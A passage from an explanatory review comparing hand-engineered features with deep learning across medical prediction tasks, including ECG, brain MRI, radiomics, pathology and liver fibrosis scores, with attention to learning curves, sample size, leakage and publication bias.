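In predicting future atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the features reached an AUC of 0.85 with 100,000 recordings, and the network needed about seven times as many to match them. These training sets are much larger than a clinical cohort, but only 8,737 of the 806,523 training recordings came from patients who later developed the condition. At that rate, 100,000 recordings include about 1,100 cases and 700,000 include about 7,600. The features were ahead with 10,000 recordings,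 which include roughly 108 cases, close to the median of 100 outcome events in the review of 118 clinical models described earlier.

Two details weaken the sevenfold figure. Zvuloni and colleagues list no training-set sizes between 500,000 and the full 806,523, so the crossing at 700,000 appears to be interpolated. The candidate features for this task also included self-reported clinical variables and the patient's age, which the network did not receive. Atrial fibrillation becomes much more common with age, and the network would have had to infer age from the tracing.

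For age estimation, by contrast, the network was more accurate than the random forest at every training size. On the full set of 1.85 million recordings, the network was off by 6.3 years on average and the random forest by 10.6. Zvuloni and colleagues attribute this to the features, which cardiologists and engineers designed over decades to reveal heart disease, not age.

The full-set result supports that explanation. The features' score stays at 0.60 even with 1.85 million recordings, which cannot be due to a lack of labels, so the features must leave out information about age that the tracing contains. The network's early lead may also arise because every recording has an informative age label, while 1,000 recordings include only about 11 cases of future atrial fibrillation.

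The learning curves also depend on settings that the team tuned on the full training set and reused at every smaller size. One was the number of engineered features to keep, which is much harder to choose with 1,000 labels than with 800,000. A real small study would not have had settings tuned on so much data, or a network design already proven on two million tracings.

The fused model did not improve on the network for any of the three tasks. Its mean AUPRC for diagnosis was 0.90, its AUC for future atrial fibrillation was 0.86, and its average error for age was 6.26 years, against 6.32 for the network. Zvuloni and colleagues concluded that the network had already learned the information in the engineered features. That is plausible with a million recordings and does not contradict the liver study, where the network had at most 826 scans to train on. For diagnosis, the fused model also improved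 more slowly than either of its parts as the training set grew, which the team attributed to the fused model's complexity.

An earlier hybrid model from the same group complicates the conclusion. Its learned features came from a network trained on more than a million additional recordings to detect existing atrial fibrillation. Those features alone gave an AUC of 0.82 for future atrial fibrillation, and adding engineered features raised it to 0.91, higher than any AUC in the later study. Combining the two helped because the network was trained for a related but different task. Pre-training can also reduce the number of labels needed, by up to a factor of nine in *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025).

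In the July 2023 journal version, Zvuloni and colleagues kept these findings and confirmed them on a second dataset, PTB-XL. They added advice to prefer deep learning for a non-traditional task with a large dataset, and engineered features for a classical task "and/or" a small dataset. Their age results do not support the "or", because the network performed better with only 1,000 recordings. In their data, the type of task was a more reliable guide to which method performed better than the number of recordings was.

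### The dispute over brain scans

UK Biobank, a British research project with about 500,000 volunteers, has collected brain scans from many thousands of them. Three teams plotted learning curves using these scans in 2020 and 2021 and disagreed about whether deep learning helps.

Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) compared linear models, kernel methods and neural networks in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*. Kernel methods draw curved boundaries using a fixed measure of similarity. The main task was to sort people into ten groups by age and sex. The researchers first checked the models on two standard collections of small images. With 8,000 training images, convolutional networks beat the best kernel method by 2.9 percentage points on handwritten digits and 3.4 on pictures of clothing.

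The advantage over linear models disappeared on brain scans. With standard measurements of brain regions from 8,000 people, the best kernel method was right 37.6% of the time and the worst linear model 38.3%. Networks trained on single slices through the brain scored 35% to 37%, and logistic regression on the same slices scored 36% to 38%. All the models kept improving as the training set grew, and even the linear ones had not levelled off at 8,000 scans.

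Schulz and colleagues tentatively suggested that noise was responsible. When they added enough random noise to a compressed version of the digit images, the gap between linear and kernel methods closed and the curves resembled those for brain scans. Noise can blur a curved boundary between two groups until a straight line separates them as well as a curved one. The experiment shows that noise could produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

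Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, found the opposite with a small network that took the whole three-dimensional scan as input. The network estimated age better than elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, at every training-set size from 50 to 12,949 people. It was also better at telling men from women, a task for which elastic net used measurements of brain regions.

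| Training subjects | Elastic net on region measurements | ResNet-50 | Small 3D network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

This is the clearest counterexample to the view that engineered features must win when there are few labels. The age result at 50 people is less clear-cut than it looks, because Peng and colleagues decided when to stop training using a validation set, which had 518 people in the main experiment. For the sex task they used the model from the final stage of training, so the result at 100 people does not depend on choosing when to stop.

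Schulz and colleagues had tested the same 3D network during peer review, with 8,000 scans. They reported an R² of 0.61 for age, the same as for a linear model. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (2021), Abrol, Fu and colleagues traced this result to a coding error that swapped the true and predicted ages in the formula for R². R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true ages. Suppose the true ages have a variance of 56, the predictions have a variance of 42, and the average squared error is 14. The correct R² is 1 − 14/56 = 0.75, but the swap uses the variance of the predictions instead and gives 1 − 14/42 = 0.67. After correcting the code, Abrol and colleagues found that the network beat the standard methods.

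They also argued that Schulz and colleagues had removed the networks' main advantage in most experiments by giving them ready-made features or single slices. In their own test on the ten age and sex groups, 3D networks trained on 10,000 whole scans were right 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the best standard method. They then fed the network's learned features to the standard methods, which performed about as well as the network. The advantage therefore came from the features, not from a more flexible classification head.

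The correction settles the age result but does not change the other results of Schulz and colleagues, including their finding that networks gain nothing from ready-made brain measurements. That finding is consistent with the point that the benefit comes from learning the features. In the comparison by Abrol and colleagues, the best standard method used random projection, which compresses a scan by taking randomly weighted sums of its points. That step uses no medical knowledge, so outperforming it is little evidence that networks would outperform well-designed features.

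A strong baseline can also shrink the network's lead. With 8,000 scans, Schulz and colleagues identified sex correctly 98.0% of the time using a linear model on a compressed version of the whole scan and 98.9% of the time using the 3D network. The elastic net in the table stayed below 89% even with more people. The teams prepared their scans differently, so the comparison is rough, but changing the linear model's input seems to have mattered more than replacing the model with a network.

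The network's design and training matter as much as the number of training cases. With 2,072 training scans, Peng and colleagues' network had an average error of 3.67 years without safeguards against overfitting. Randomly shifting and mirroring the scans and switching off parts of the network during training reduced the error to 2.82 years. Doubling the training set in the same study lowered the error by 0.3 to 0.4 years, so the safeguards helped about as much as having four to seven times as many scans. Adding one layer raised the error again, to 3.59 years. Two competent teams could therefore easily report very different crossover sizes for the same patients.

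Age and sex are convenient targets because researchers have them for almost everyone, but doctors don't need a scan to learn them. Abrol and colleagues included one task closer to clinical use, estimating scores on a 30-point test of memory and thinking from 428 training scans in an Alzheimer's research cohort. The network's average error was 1.74 points, compared with 1.81 for the best standard method. The difference was statistically significant across repeated splits of the data, but too small to matter to a patient.

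### Experiments that give both models the same inputs

Some learning curves compare a simple and a flexible model on identical inputs. They measure how much data the classification head needs, but not how much data is needed to learn the features.

In *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms*, Bourached, Bonkhoff and colleagues (2024) predicted stroke severity from the location of the damage in 1,430 patients. Deep networks marked the damaged tissue on each scan, and principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduced each resulting map from 902,629 points to 504 numbers. A linear model and an eight-layer network both received these 504 numbers.

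| Training patients | Linear model, R² | Eight-layer network, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| 300 | 0.292 | 0.296 |
| 900 | 0.316 | 0.337 |

This is a classic example of a crossing, at about 300 patients, but the differences between the models are much too small for one ordinary study to detect. Bourached and colleagues averaged over 500 random splits of the data and got confidence intervals of only about ±0.006. These intervals imply that the R² from a single split varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, more than twice the largest gap in the table. A team with one training set and one test set could therefore have found either model ahead at any of the three sizes.

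The 100-patient models also relied on data from additional patients, which a real study of 100 patients would not have. Bourached and colleagues used a validation set of 229 labelled patients to choose among 49 combinations of settings. The compression step must have used other patients' scans too, because 100 scans cannot yield 504 components.

The curves do not follow the D/n pattern from the previous section. Under that pattern, going from 300 to 900 patients should bring a third of the improvement gained from 100 to 300. For the linear model it brought almost twice as much, 0.024 against 0.013. A D/n curve fitted to the first two points would therefore have flattened too soon.

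Flexible models appeared to need much more data in an older simulation, which is the source of the previous section's figure of ten times as many events per predictor. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, started with three real cohorts of patients with head and neck cancer, severe brain injury or minor head injury. They copied the patients 6 to 20 times to create large artificial cohorts and generated new outcomes from a known model. They then trained five methods on increasingly large samples and repeated each step 100 times.

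Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that logistic regression reached a stable AUC with about 20 to 50 events per predictor, while random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (a type of kernel method) were still unstable with more than 200. For a model with ten predictors, logistic regression would need about 200 to 500 deaths, and the other three would still be unstable with more than 2,000. To make the comparison fair, they used each of the five methods in turn to generate the outcomes. A method usually did best on outcomes it had generated.

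The tenfold figure depends partly on how van der Ploeg and colleagues defined a sufficient sample. They required the AUC on the training data to exceed the AUC on new patients by less than 0.01. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly regardless of how well it predicts, so it can fail this test however many cases it is trained on. They report that their random forests did about as well as logistic regression on new patients. The networks were also small models from 2014 with default settings, so the result is weak evidence about modern networks.

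### Learning curves from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly measure how many labels a given pipeline needs, and less often when one kind of feature starts to outperform another. Their results suggest that the number of labels needed depends on the task. In *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026), researchers trained models to assign ten different diagnoses to clinical documents. The ten learning curves differed significantly, even though the source, preparation and algorithms were the same for every diagnosis.

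The learning curves differed between tasks because of vocabulary. Tasks with many strongly predictive words had steep curves, while tasks with many irrelevant but distracting words had shallow ones. With 10,000 training documents, accuracy was about 0.02 lower for every additional 100 distracting words, after the researchers excluded one outlying task. The models learned the essential clinical terms from the first 600 to 1,000 documents, and further documents mainly reduced the influence of other words. A radiomics model with hundreds of irrelevant texture measures has a similar problem.

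Because learning curves differ between tasks, a team may want to estimate its own before paying for more labels. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) offers a way to do this for large pre-trained networks on chest X-rays. It fits the curve AUC = α − βn^(−γ) to results from small training sets, where n is the number of labelled images, α is the plateau, β sets how far below the plateau the model starts, and γ sets how fast that gap closes. With α = 0.95, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, the AUC is 0.81 with 50 images, 0.88 with 200 and 0.94 with 5,000. In the study, the slope of the curve at about 50 images correlated strongly with the final plateau.

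That helps in deciding whether more labels are worth buying, but predicting a crossover size requires much more precision. Suppose we compare that network with engineered features whose AUC is 0.90 − 0.2n^(−0.5). The two curves meet at 256 images. If the network's true plateau is 0.93 instead of 0.95, they meet at about 711, and if it is 0.91, at 6,400. An error of 0.04 in the plateau is easy to make when estimating from 50 images, and here it changes the crossover size by a factor of 25.

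## Published comparisons on small patient cohorts

Researchers seldom plot learning curves. Most published studies instead train both kinds of model on every available patient and compare their scores on one test set. Such a study covers only one training-set size, so it can show which model did better at that size but not whether a shortage of labels was the reason.

### The spleen study

The claim that hand-crafted features can "overcome sample size limitations" is based on a comparison in a small cohort. Wang and colleagues trained a random forest with hand-crafted features and a deep learning model, each on about 74 patients. On the 19 test patients, the random forest's AUC was 0.19 higher.

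For each slice, five engineered features summarise the brightness of the spleen. Each of forty Gabor filters responds to stripes of one width and direction and provides two more features. Another four, including circularity, describe the spleen's shape, and the last two are fractal dimensions, which measure how jagged it is.

Software calculates a fractal dimension by covering the outline with square boxes and counting how many it needs as the boxes shrink. For a smooth curve, halving the box size doubles the count, which gives a dimension of log 2 / log 2 = 1. If a jagged outline needs 2.3 times as many boxes, its dimension is log 2.3 / log 2, or about 1.2.

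That makes 91 numbers per slice, more than there were training patients. Only six of them describe the shape of the spleen. The 80 Gabor numbers are general texture measures, although a tear appears on CT as a line or branching streak, which Gabor filters can detect.

Wang and colleagues seem to have put less work into the deep model. They compared five classifiers on the engineered features but reported only one network design, a pre-trained ResNet-50 followed by a recurrent network that processes the slices one at a time. A different pre-trained network or a simpler classification head might have scored higher on the same 74 patients.

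### How much of the gap could be chance

With 19 test patients, both AUCs are rough estimates. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUC of A measured on t torn and h healthy spleens:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (t − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (t × h)

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random torn spleens both outrank a random healthy one. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the chance that one random torn spleen outranks two random healthy ones. Suppose the test set had nine torn and ten healthy spleens. For the random forest, Q₁ is 0.835 and Q₂ is 0.867, so:

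SE² = [0.0819 + 8 × 0.0068 + 9 × 0.0390] / 90 = 0.0054

| | Random forest | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Standard error | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.77 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.96 |

If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.074² + 0.121², or 0.14. The gap of 0.19 is then 1.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.47. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in about 18% of such test sets.

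The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. Both models scored the same 19 patients, and an ambiguous scan is likely to be hard for both, so their errors should partly cancel when one AUC is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the 18% drops to about 7%. It falls below the usual 5% only if the correlation is about 0.6 or higher. Calculating the actual correlation would require both models' scores for each patient.

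The random forest's result has some further support, because the model also had an AUC of 0.91 in cross-validation on the training set, which was four times as large. That figure is slightly inflated, since it was the best of five classifiers. The deep model's 0.72 is much less certain, and the claim about sample size depends equally on both results.

### Labels hidden in the outlines

In the spleen study, Wang and colleagues gave both models the outlined and cropped spleen. The outlining software was trained on labels from 108 other patients with healthy spleens, so both models benefited from those labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show what either approach could do with 74 unmarked scans alone.

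The software may also be less accurate on torn spleens, where accuracy matters most. Its average Dice score, which measures overlap with hand-drawn outlines, was 0.87 out of a perfect 1. But Wang and colleagues had these outlines for only 37 of their patients, 36 of whom had healthy spleens.

*Automated Koos Classification of Vestibular Schwannoma* (Kujawa, Dorent and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how much an outline contributes. A vestibular schwannoma is a benign tumour on the nerve between the inner ear and the brain. Its Koos grade, from I to IV, depends on how far it has grown out of the ear canal and whether it presses on the brainstem. The study used MR scans of 308 patients, all from one scanner.

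Kujawa and colleagues reduced each patient to nine numbers for their engineered model: the tumour's volume, its shortest distance to each of seven nearby brain structures, and its area of contact with the cerebellum on the same side. They compared a random forest trained on these numbers with two standard neural network designs on 62 test patients. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found and equal 1 for a perfect model. The ranges cover different types of MR scan.

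| Input | DenseNet | EfficientNet | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 0.41–0.52 | 0.31–0.47 | – |
| Outline of the tumour | 0.86–0.89 | 0.64–0.66 | – |
| Outlines of the tumour and nearby structures | 0.83–0.90 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 |

Replacing the scan with an outline of the tumour raised DenseNet's score from about 0.5 to almost 0.9. Switching from learned to engineered features added far less. In five-fold cross-validation on all 308 patients, the random forest scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than DenseNet, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Even a rule with three cut-offs on tumour volume scored 76% to 79%, well above the networks given only the scan.

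Kujawa and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of learned features to the small number of grades, and point out that an outline contains more information than a grade. A grade has four possible values, so it contains at most two bits. An outline labels every point in the scan as tumour or not, and a single 256 × 256 slice has 65,536 points. Neighbouring points usually have the same label, so the outline of a slice contains much less than 65,536 bits, but still far more than two. The networks that had only the scan needed to learn from the grades alone which part of the head was relevant.

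Many people worked on those outlines. The treating team had outlined the tumours slice by slice in radiosurgery planning software. A separate program took about five hours per scan to mark the brain structures, relying on 30 scans that people had labelled by hand. Kujawa and colleagues then trained a network to reproduce both sets of outlines quickly.

In both studies, engineering the features moved much of the annotation elsewhere, which can still save work. Outlining healthy spleens shifts the work from scarce injured patients to plentiful uninjured ones, and a team can reuse the outlining software for other diseases of the spleen. Pre-training also moves annotation, since the ResNet-50 in the spleen study had learned from labelled photographs. This advantage disappears when no suitable software exists, because someone then has to outline the organ or tumour in every patient, which usually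 takes longer than recording a diagnosis.

The definition of the Koos grade also partly explains the schwannoma result. Volume, distance and contact closely match the criteria doctors use to assign the grade, much as the brightness measures in the liver study matched what radiologists look for. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for predicting whether a cancer will return.

### A tissue pattern that experts struggle to see

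Engineered features did clearly worse in Pleasure, Redekop and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers*. The task was to recognise reactive stroma, connective tissue that has changed in response to a nearby tumour, on microscope slides of removed prostates. With 169 training patients, the deep model reached an AUC of 0.85 and the best engineered model 0.728. (The training, validation and test groups add up to 262 patients, seven more than the 255 in the study's own total.)

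Software measured the engineered features, which were the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei and 29 properties of the collagen fibres, such as their length and alignment. On average, reactive stroma had larger nuclei and shorter, less orderly fibres. These differences were statistically clear but too small to classify individual patches of tissue well. The measurements also relied on neural networks, one to outline the nuclei and another to predict how the collagen would look under a specialised microscope.

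For the deep model, Pleasure and colleagues used the foundation model UNI and left its weights unchanged. UNI turned each patch into 1,024 numbers, and they trained only a small two-layer classification head on the prostate labels. They also tried several classifiers on the engineered features, including a small neural network. Since both approaches used the labels only to train a classifier, most of the 0.12 gap probably comes from the features.

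Pathologists did poorly on the same task. Four of them each judged 100 patches, half of which were reactive. The most accurate was right 59% of the time, compared with 70% for the deep model. Agreement between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.01 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pathologists who cannot reliably see the pattern can give an engineer little guidance on what to measure. Learning theory predicts that engineered features will have a high approximation error in this situation, so the crossover should come early.

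However, this study used an unusual rule to label patches. A patch counted as reactive if it lay within a clinically significant tumour, and as normal if it came from a patient with low-grade disease and lay at least 10 mm from any tumour. The rule labels every patch automatically, so labels were plentiful even though patients were few. But many of the reactive and normal patches came from different patients, so a network could rely on differences between their slides, such as staining, that have nothing to do with stroma. Pleasure and colleagues standardised the stain colours, which reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

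### Sixty-nine radiomics comparisons

The 2023 review of 69 radiomics studies, cited earlier for its median of 196 training patients, gives a broader picture than single studies, which can be picked to support either side. It covers work from 2017 to 2021 in which researchers trained both a deep model and a standard radiomics model to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Nearly nine in ten of the studies concerned tumours.

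| | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep model better | 49 of 66 (74%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Engineered features better | 13 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| No difference | 4 (6%) | 3 (15%) |
| Median AUC gain of the deep model | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Median number of test patients | 73 | 94 |

Most of these comparisons are weak evidence on their own. With 73 test patients and AUCs of around 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the two AUCs is about 0.07 if their errors are independent and 0.05 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The median internal gain is smaller than either standard error.

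Deep models won 49 of the 62 internal comparisons that had a winner. If the two approaches were equally good, each should win about 31, give or take eight, so the internal results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The external results are borderline, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time. Either the deep models were better, or something about the studies systematically favoured them.

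Pre-trained networks had a larger median gain over engineered features (0.07 in internal validation and 0.09 in external validation) than networks without pre-training (0.02 and 0.01). This fits the prediction that pre-training lowers the crossover size. But suitable pre-trained weights existed mainly for two-dimensional networks, which also gained more than three-dimensional ones, so the effect of pre-training cannot be separated from the effect of using two-dimensional networks. In 15 of the 69 studies, researchers used the network only to compute features, without training it on the medical images. The "deep models" that outperformed engineered features in this tally therefore often relied on pre-trained features rather than end-to-end training.

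The engineered models used standard radiomics features, so their losses reveal little about purpose-built features such as the nine schwannoma numbers.

Fused models did better than both of their parts in 20 of 28 internal comparisons and 5 of 8 external ones. The median gains were small, at 0.02 and 0.025 respectively.

### Leakage, tuning and publication bias

Leakage can easily produce errors larger than the performance gaps reported in the review, and some of the 69 studies appear to have used all their patients to select features before splitting the data.

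Demircioğlu (2021) tested this mistake on ten datasets and found that it raised the AUC by a median of about 0.10, twice the typical internal gain of deep models in the review. On a prostate MRI dataset with 100 patients and 7,105 features, the faulty procedure gave a perfect AUC of 1.0, while the correct one gave 0.85. The inflation tended to be greater with fewer patients per feature.

*Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* examines a related mistake. Oversampling balances a dataset by adding copies of patients from the smaller outcome group, or synthetic patients who resemble them. If a team does this before splitting the data, near-identical cases can end up in both the training and test sets.

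Reporting the best cross-validation result from many models can also inflate the score, even if every model was trained correctly. In tests on 32 radiomics datasets, Demircioğlu found that the selected models had an average AUC of 0.75 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.66 on patients held out beforehand. Nested cross-validation, which selects a model in an inner loop and scores it in an outer loop on patients not used for the selection, largely removed the bias. Of the 69 studies in the review, 18 used cross-validation without a separate internal test group.

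Evaluation errors can favour either approach. Selecting radiomics features using all patients, including the test patients, overstates the engineered model's performance and hides part of any real advantage of deep learning. Using the test patients to decide when to stop training a network overstates the deep model's performance. Papers rarely give enough detail to show which error occurred.

Uneven tuning is more likely to favour deep learning, because many of these papers set out to show that it works better. A team whose first network disappoints may try others while leaving the engineered baseline alone. Suppose five networks all have a true AUC of 0.80, and a team tests them on the same 73 patients and reports the best. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best score will be about 0.84 on average. That gain of 0.04 is almost as large as the median gain in the review, even though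 none of the networks is better than an engineered model with an AUC of 0.80. The review used the highest AUC when a paper reported several, which may have added to this effect.

Publication bias probably works in the same direction. Researchers may not publish a new network that loses to an older method, especially if they suspect they trained it badly. Nobody knows what share of these losses is published, but if the two approaches won equally often, publishing every deep-learning win and about a quarter of the losses would produce the 49-to-13 split.

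A researcher can avoid much of this by running both approaches on many datasets and publishing all the results. Demircioğlu (2023) did this with ten datasets in *Deep Features from Pretrained Networks Do Not Outperform Hand-Crafted Features in Radiomics*. The AUC was 0.775 for features from pre-trained networks and 0.789 for hand-crafted ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Demircioğlu also wrote the review of 69 studies, so a prior commitment to either side does not explain why the two results differ. The benchmark gives some reason to think that published studies overstate the advantage of deep learning, at least for pre-trained features.

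### Reviews and comparisons since 2023

Pooled results give little support to the view that radiomics is the natural choice for small cohorts, though they do not refute it. Recent reviews still take this view. Neha and Shukla call radiomics well suited to small cohorts, and *Radiomics*, a review from May 2026, describes hand-crafted features as reliable in small samples.

Three meta-analyses combine results from many studies and report separate averages for engineered features and deep learning. *Diagnostic accuracy of radiomics and artificial intelligence models* (2024) covers the spread of head and neck cancer to lymph nodes. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* (January 2026) covers deposits in the neck arteries. *Prediction Models for Pathological Response to Neoadjuvant Chemoradiotherapy* (October 2026) covers the response of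 rectal cancer to treatment before surgery.

| Task | Engineered features, pooled AUC (95% interval) | Deep learning, pooled AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node spread | 0.91 (0.83–0.92) | 0.92 (0.85–0.95) |
| Carotid plaque | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Rectal cancer response | 0.885 (0.852–0.911) | 0.919 (0.877–0.948) |

Deep learning has a slightly higher average in all three comparisons, but the averages come largely from different studies with different patients. If radiomics teams took on harder cases, their average would be lower even with equally good models. The difference for lymph nodes was far from significant (p = 0.993). For rectal cancer, the researchers did not test the difference. They expect a new study of any of the model types they reviewed to have an AUC between 0.72 and 0.95, a range almost seven times as wide as the gap between the two averages.

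The same caution applies to *Handcrafted vs. Deep Radiomics vs. Fusion vs. Deep Learning* (Salmanpour, Mehrnia and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review. Among 226 studies that used PET or SPECT, scans that track a radioactive tracer, models with learned features had the highest mean accuracy (0.86). Fused models, some of which also included clinical data, had the highest mean AUC (also 0.86). Engineered features were still the most common choice, used in 61% of the PET studies.

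Recent studies that trained models with engineered features and models with learned features on the same patients differ on which performs better. Engineered features performed better on prostate ultrasound in *A retrospective study on predicting clinically significant prostate cancer* (2025). Learned features performed much better in *Deep learning-based radiomics model from pretreatment ADC to predict biochemical recurrence* (2024), which used MRI to predict the return of prostate cancer.

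Two studies predicted how breast cancer would respond to chemotherapy. Learned features outperformed engineered features on ultrasound in *Multimodal prediction based on ultrasound for response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy* (2025), and the two performed equally well on MRI in *Longitudinal Breast MRI for Early Treatment-Response Modeling* (2026). For thyroid cancer, engineered features outperformed learned features in *AI-based multimodal prediction of lymph node metastasis and capsular invasion* (2025).

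| Task | Engineered features, test AUC | Learned features, test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Significant prostate cancer, ultrasound | 0.78 (0.67–0.89) | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) |
| Return of prostate cancer, MRI | 0.77 (0.61–0.94) | 0.95 (0.89–1.00) |
| Breast cancer response, ultrasound | 0.72 (0.62–0.83) | 0.77 (0.66–0.87) |
| Breast cancer response, MRI | 0.67 (0.51–0.81) | 0.67 (0.53–0.81) |
| High-risk thyroid cancer | 0.76 | 0.71 |

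Most of these intervals overlap heavily, but the difference for prostate cancer recurrence was significant (p = 0.026). On breast MRI, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.18 to 0.18, so the tie is not evidence that the approaches are equivalent. A real advantage of 0.1 for either approach could easily have gone undetected.

Fused models often scored highest, but their performance depended on how researchers combined the features. In the thyroid study, a model that merged engineered and deep features early had an AUC of 0.99 on the training patients but only 0.76 on the test patients. Merging them later led to much less overfitting, with AUCs of 0.87 in training and 0.84 in testing. *Radiomics and deep learning methods for predicting the growth of subsolid nodules* (2025), a study of lung nodules, reported an AUC of 0.93 for its fused model, which was significantly higher than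 the deep model's AUC but not significantly higher than the engineered model's.

Comparing two image models also doesn't show whether either improves on the clinical information a hospital already has. In *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, Barrancotto, Di Cola and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of patients who had received a shunt to relieve high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver. They treat whether imaging improves on a strong clinical baseline as the central question. Several of the studies found that it did, but in one multicentre study the volumes of the liver and spleen alone did not predict outcomes. In the prostate MRI study, the engineered features had an AUC of 0.77, which was not significantly better than the 0.72 of a model based on clinical variables (p = 0.57).

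## Benchmarks on tables of patient data

The clinical variables that an image model has to improve on, such as age, blood results and earlier diagnoses, usually sit in a table with one row per patient. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) points out that a column such as haemoglobin carries meaning because its values can be compared across patients. Pixels lack this property, since the pixel 100 rows down and 100 across may show spleen in one scan and stomach in the next.

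A laboratory value is already an engineered feature, because an analyser computes it from a blood sample by a fixed rule. A diagnosis code likewise condenses a whole consultation into one entry. Researchers working with tables must still choose which model should combine the columns and whether to add derived columns, calculated from the existing ones.

### FIB-4, a derived column for liver scarring

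Doctors use FIB-4 to estimate fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, without taking a biopsy:

FIB-4 = age × AST / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT, enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells, are measured in units per litre. The platelet count, which tends to fall as scarring advances, is given in billions per litre. For a 60-year-old with an AST of 60, a platelet count of 150 and an ALT of 49, the score is 60 × 60 / (150 × √49) = 3,600 / 1,050, or about 3.4. This is above a common cut-off of 1.3, so the patient would go on to further tests.

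A logistic regression on the four raw columns cannot reproduce this formula. It adds the same amount to its score for every extra unit of AST, whatever the other values are. In FIB-4, ten extra units of AST add 0.57 for this patient but only 0.29 for one with twice as many platelets. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log FIB-4 = log age + log AST − log platelets − ½ log ALT

A regression on the logarithms could therefore learn the four weights, but it would need labelled patients to do so. FIB-4 fixes the weights in advance, so only the cut-off is left to choose.

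Sterling and colleagues derived the FIB-4 formula in 2006, using labels from liver biopsies of people infected with both HIV and hepatitis C. A clinic that applies FIB-4 today uses information from those patients, much as a pre-trained network uses information from earlier images. How well the formula works depends on whether scarring affects the blood in the same way in the clinic's own patients.

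### FIB-4 against a small network, TabPFN and a language model

In *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned models could extract more information from the same blood results. Their patients had fatty liver disease linked to metabolic problems, and each had had a biopsy to measure scarring. The team trained the models on 486 patients from China, tuned them on another 54, and tested them on cohorts labelled Malaysian (147 patients, 31 with advanced fibrosis) and Indian (97 patients, 32 with advanced fibrosis).

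In the Chinese cohort, FIB-4 was more strongly associated with advanced fibrosis than any of its components. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 3.39 for FIB-4, 2.07 for age and 1.56 for AST. ALT had almost no association on its own (1.06), although the formula uses it to scale AST.

The three learned models all received age, AST, ALT, platelets and FIB-4 itself. They were a small network with 354 weights; TabPFN, a much larger network pre-trained on artificial tables; and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from August 2024. GPT-4o received each patient's values as text, along with the 1.3 cut-off. Angelakis and colleagues tested it both as supplied and after fine-tuning on the Chinese patients.

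| Cohort and measure | FIB-4 | Small network | TabPFN | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, one cut-off | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Malaysia, ordinary AUC | 0.85 (0.77–0.92) | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 0.81 (0.72–0.89) | – |
| India, one cut-off | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| India, ordinary AUC | 0.63 (0.49–0.74) | 0.70 (0.59–0.80) | 0.69 (0.57–0.80) | – |

The study's main figures are in the "one cut-off" rows, labelled ROC-AUC. With a single cut-off, that area is the average of sensitivity (the share of advanced cases found) and specificity (the share of other patients correctly cleared). For TabPFN in Malaysia, it is (0.45 + 0.92) / 2, or about 0.69. The small network came first in both cohorts by this measure. By ordinary AUC, which uses the full ranking of patients, FIB-4 came first in Malaysia and last in India. The intervals overlap too much for either ordering of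 the methods to be reliable.

The cut-off favoured the small network. Angelakis and colleagues set it at a predicted risk of 0.50 for every learned model except GPT-4o, which returned only a yes-or-no answer. Only about 28% of the Chinese patients had advanced fibrosis, so a model that predicts realistic risks will seldom go above 0.50, and TabPFN missed more than half of the advanced cases. The small network's training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which raises predicted risks and puts more patients above the cut-off.

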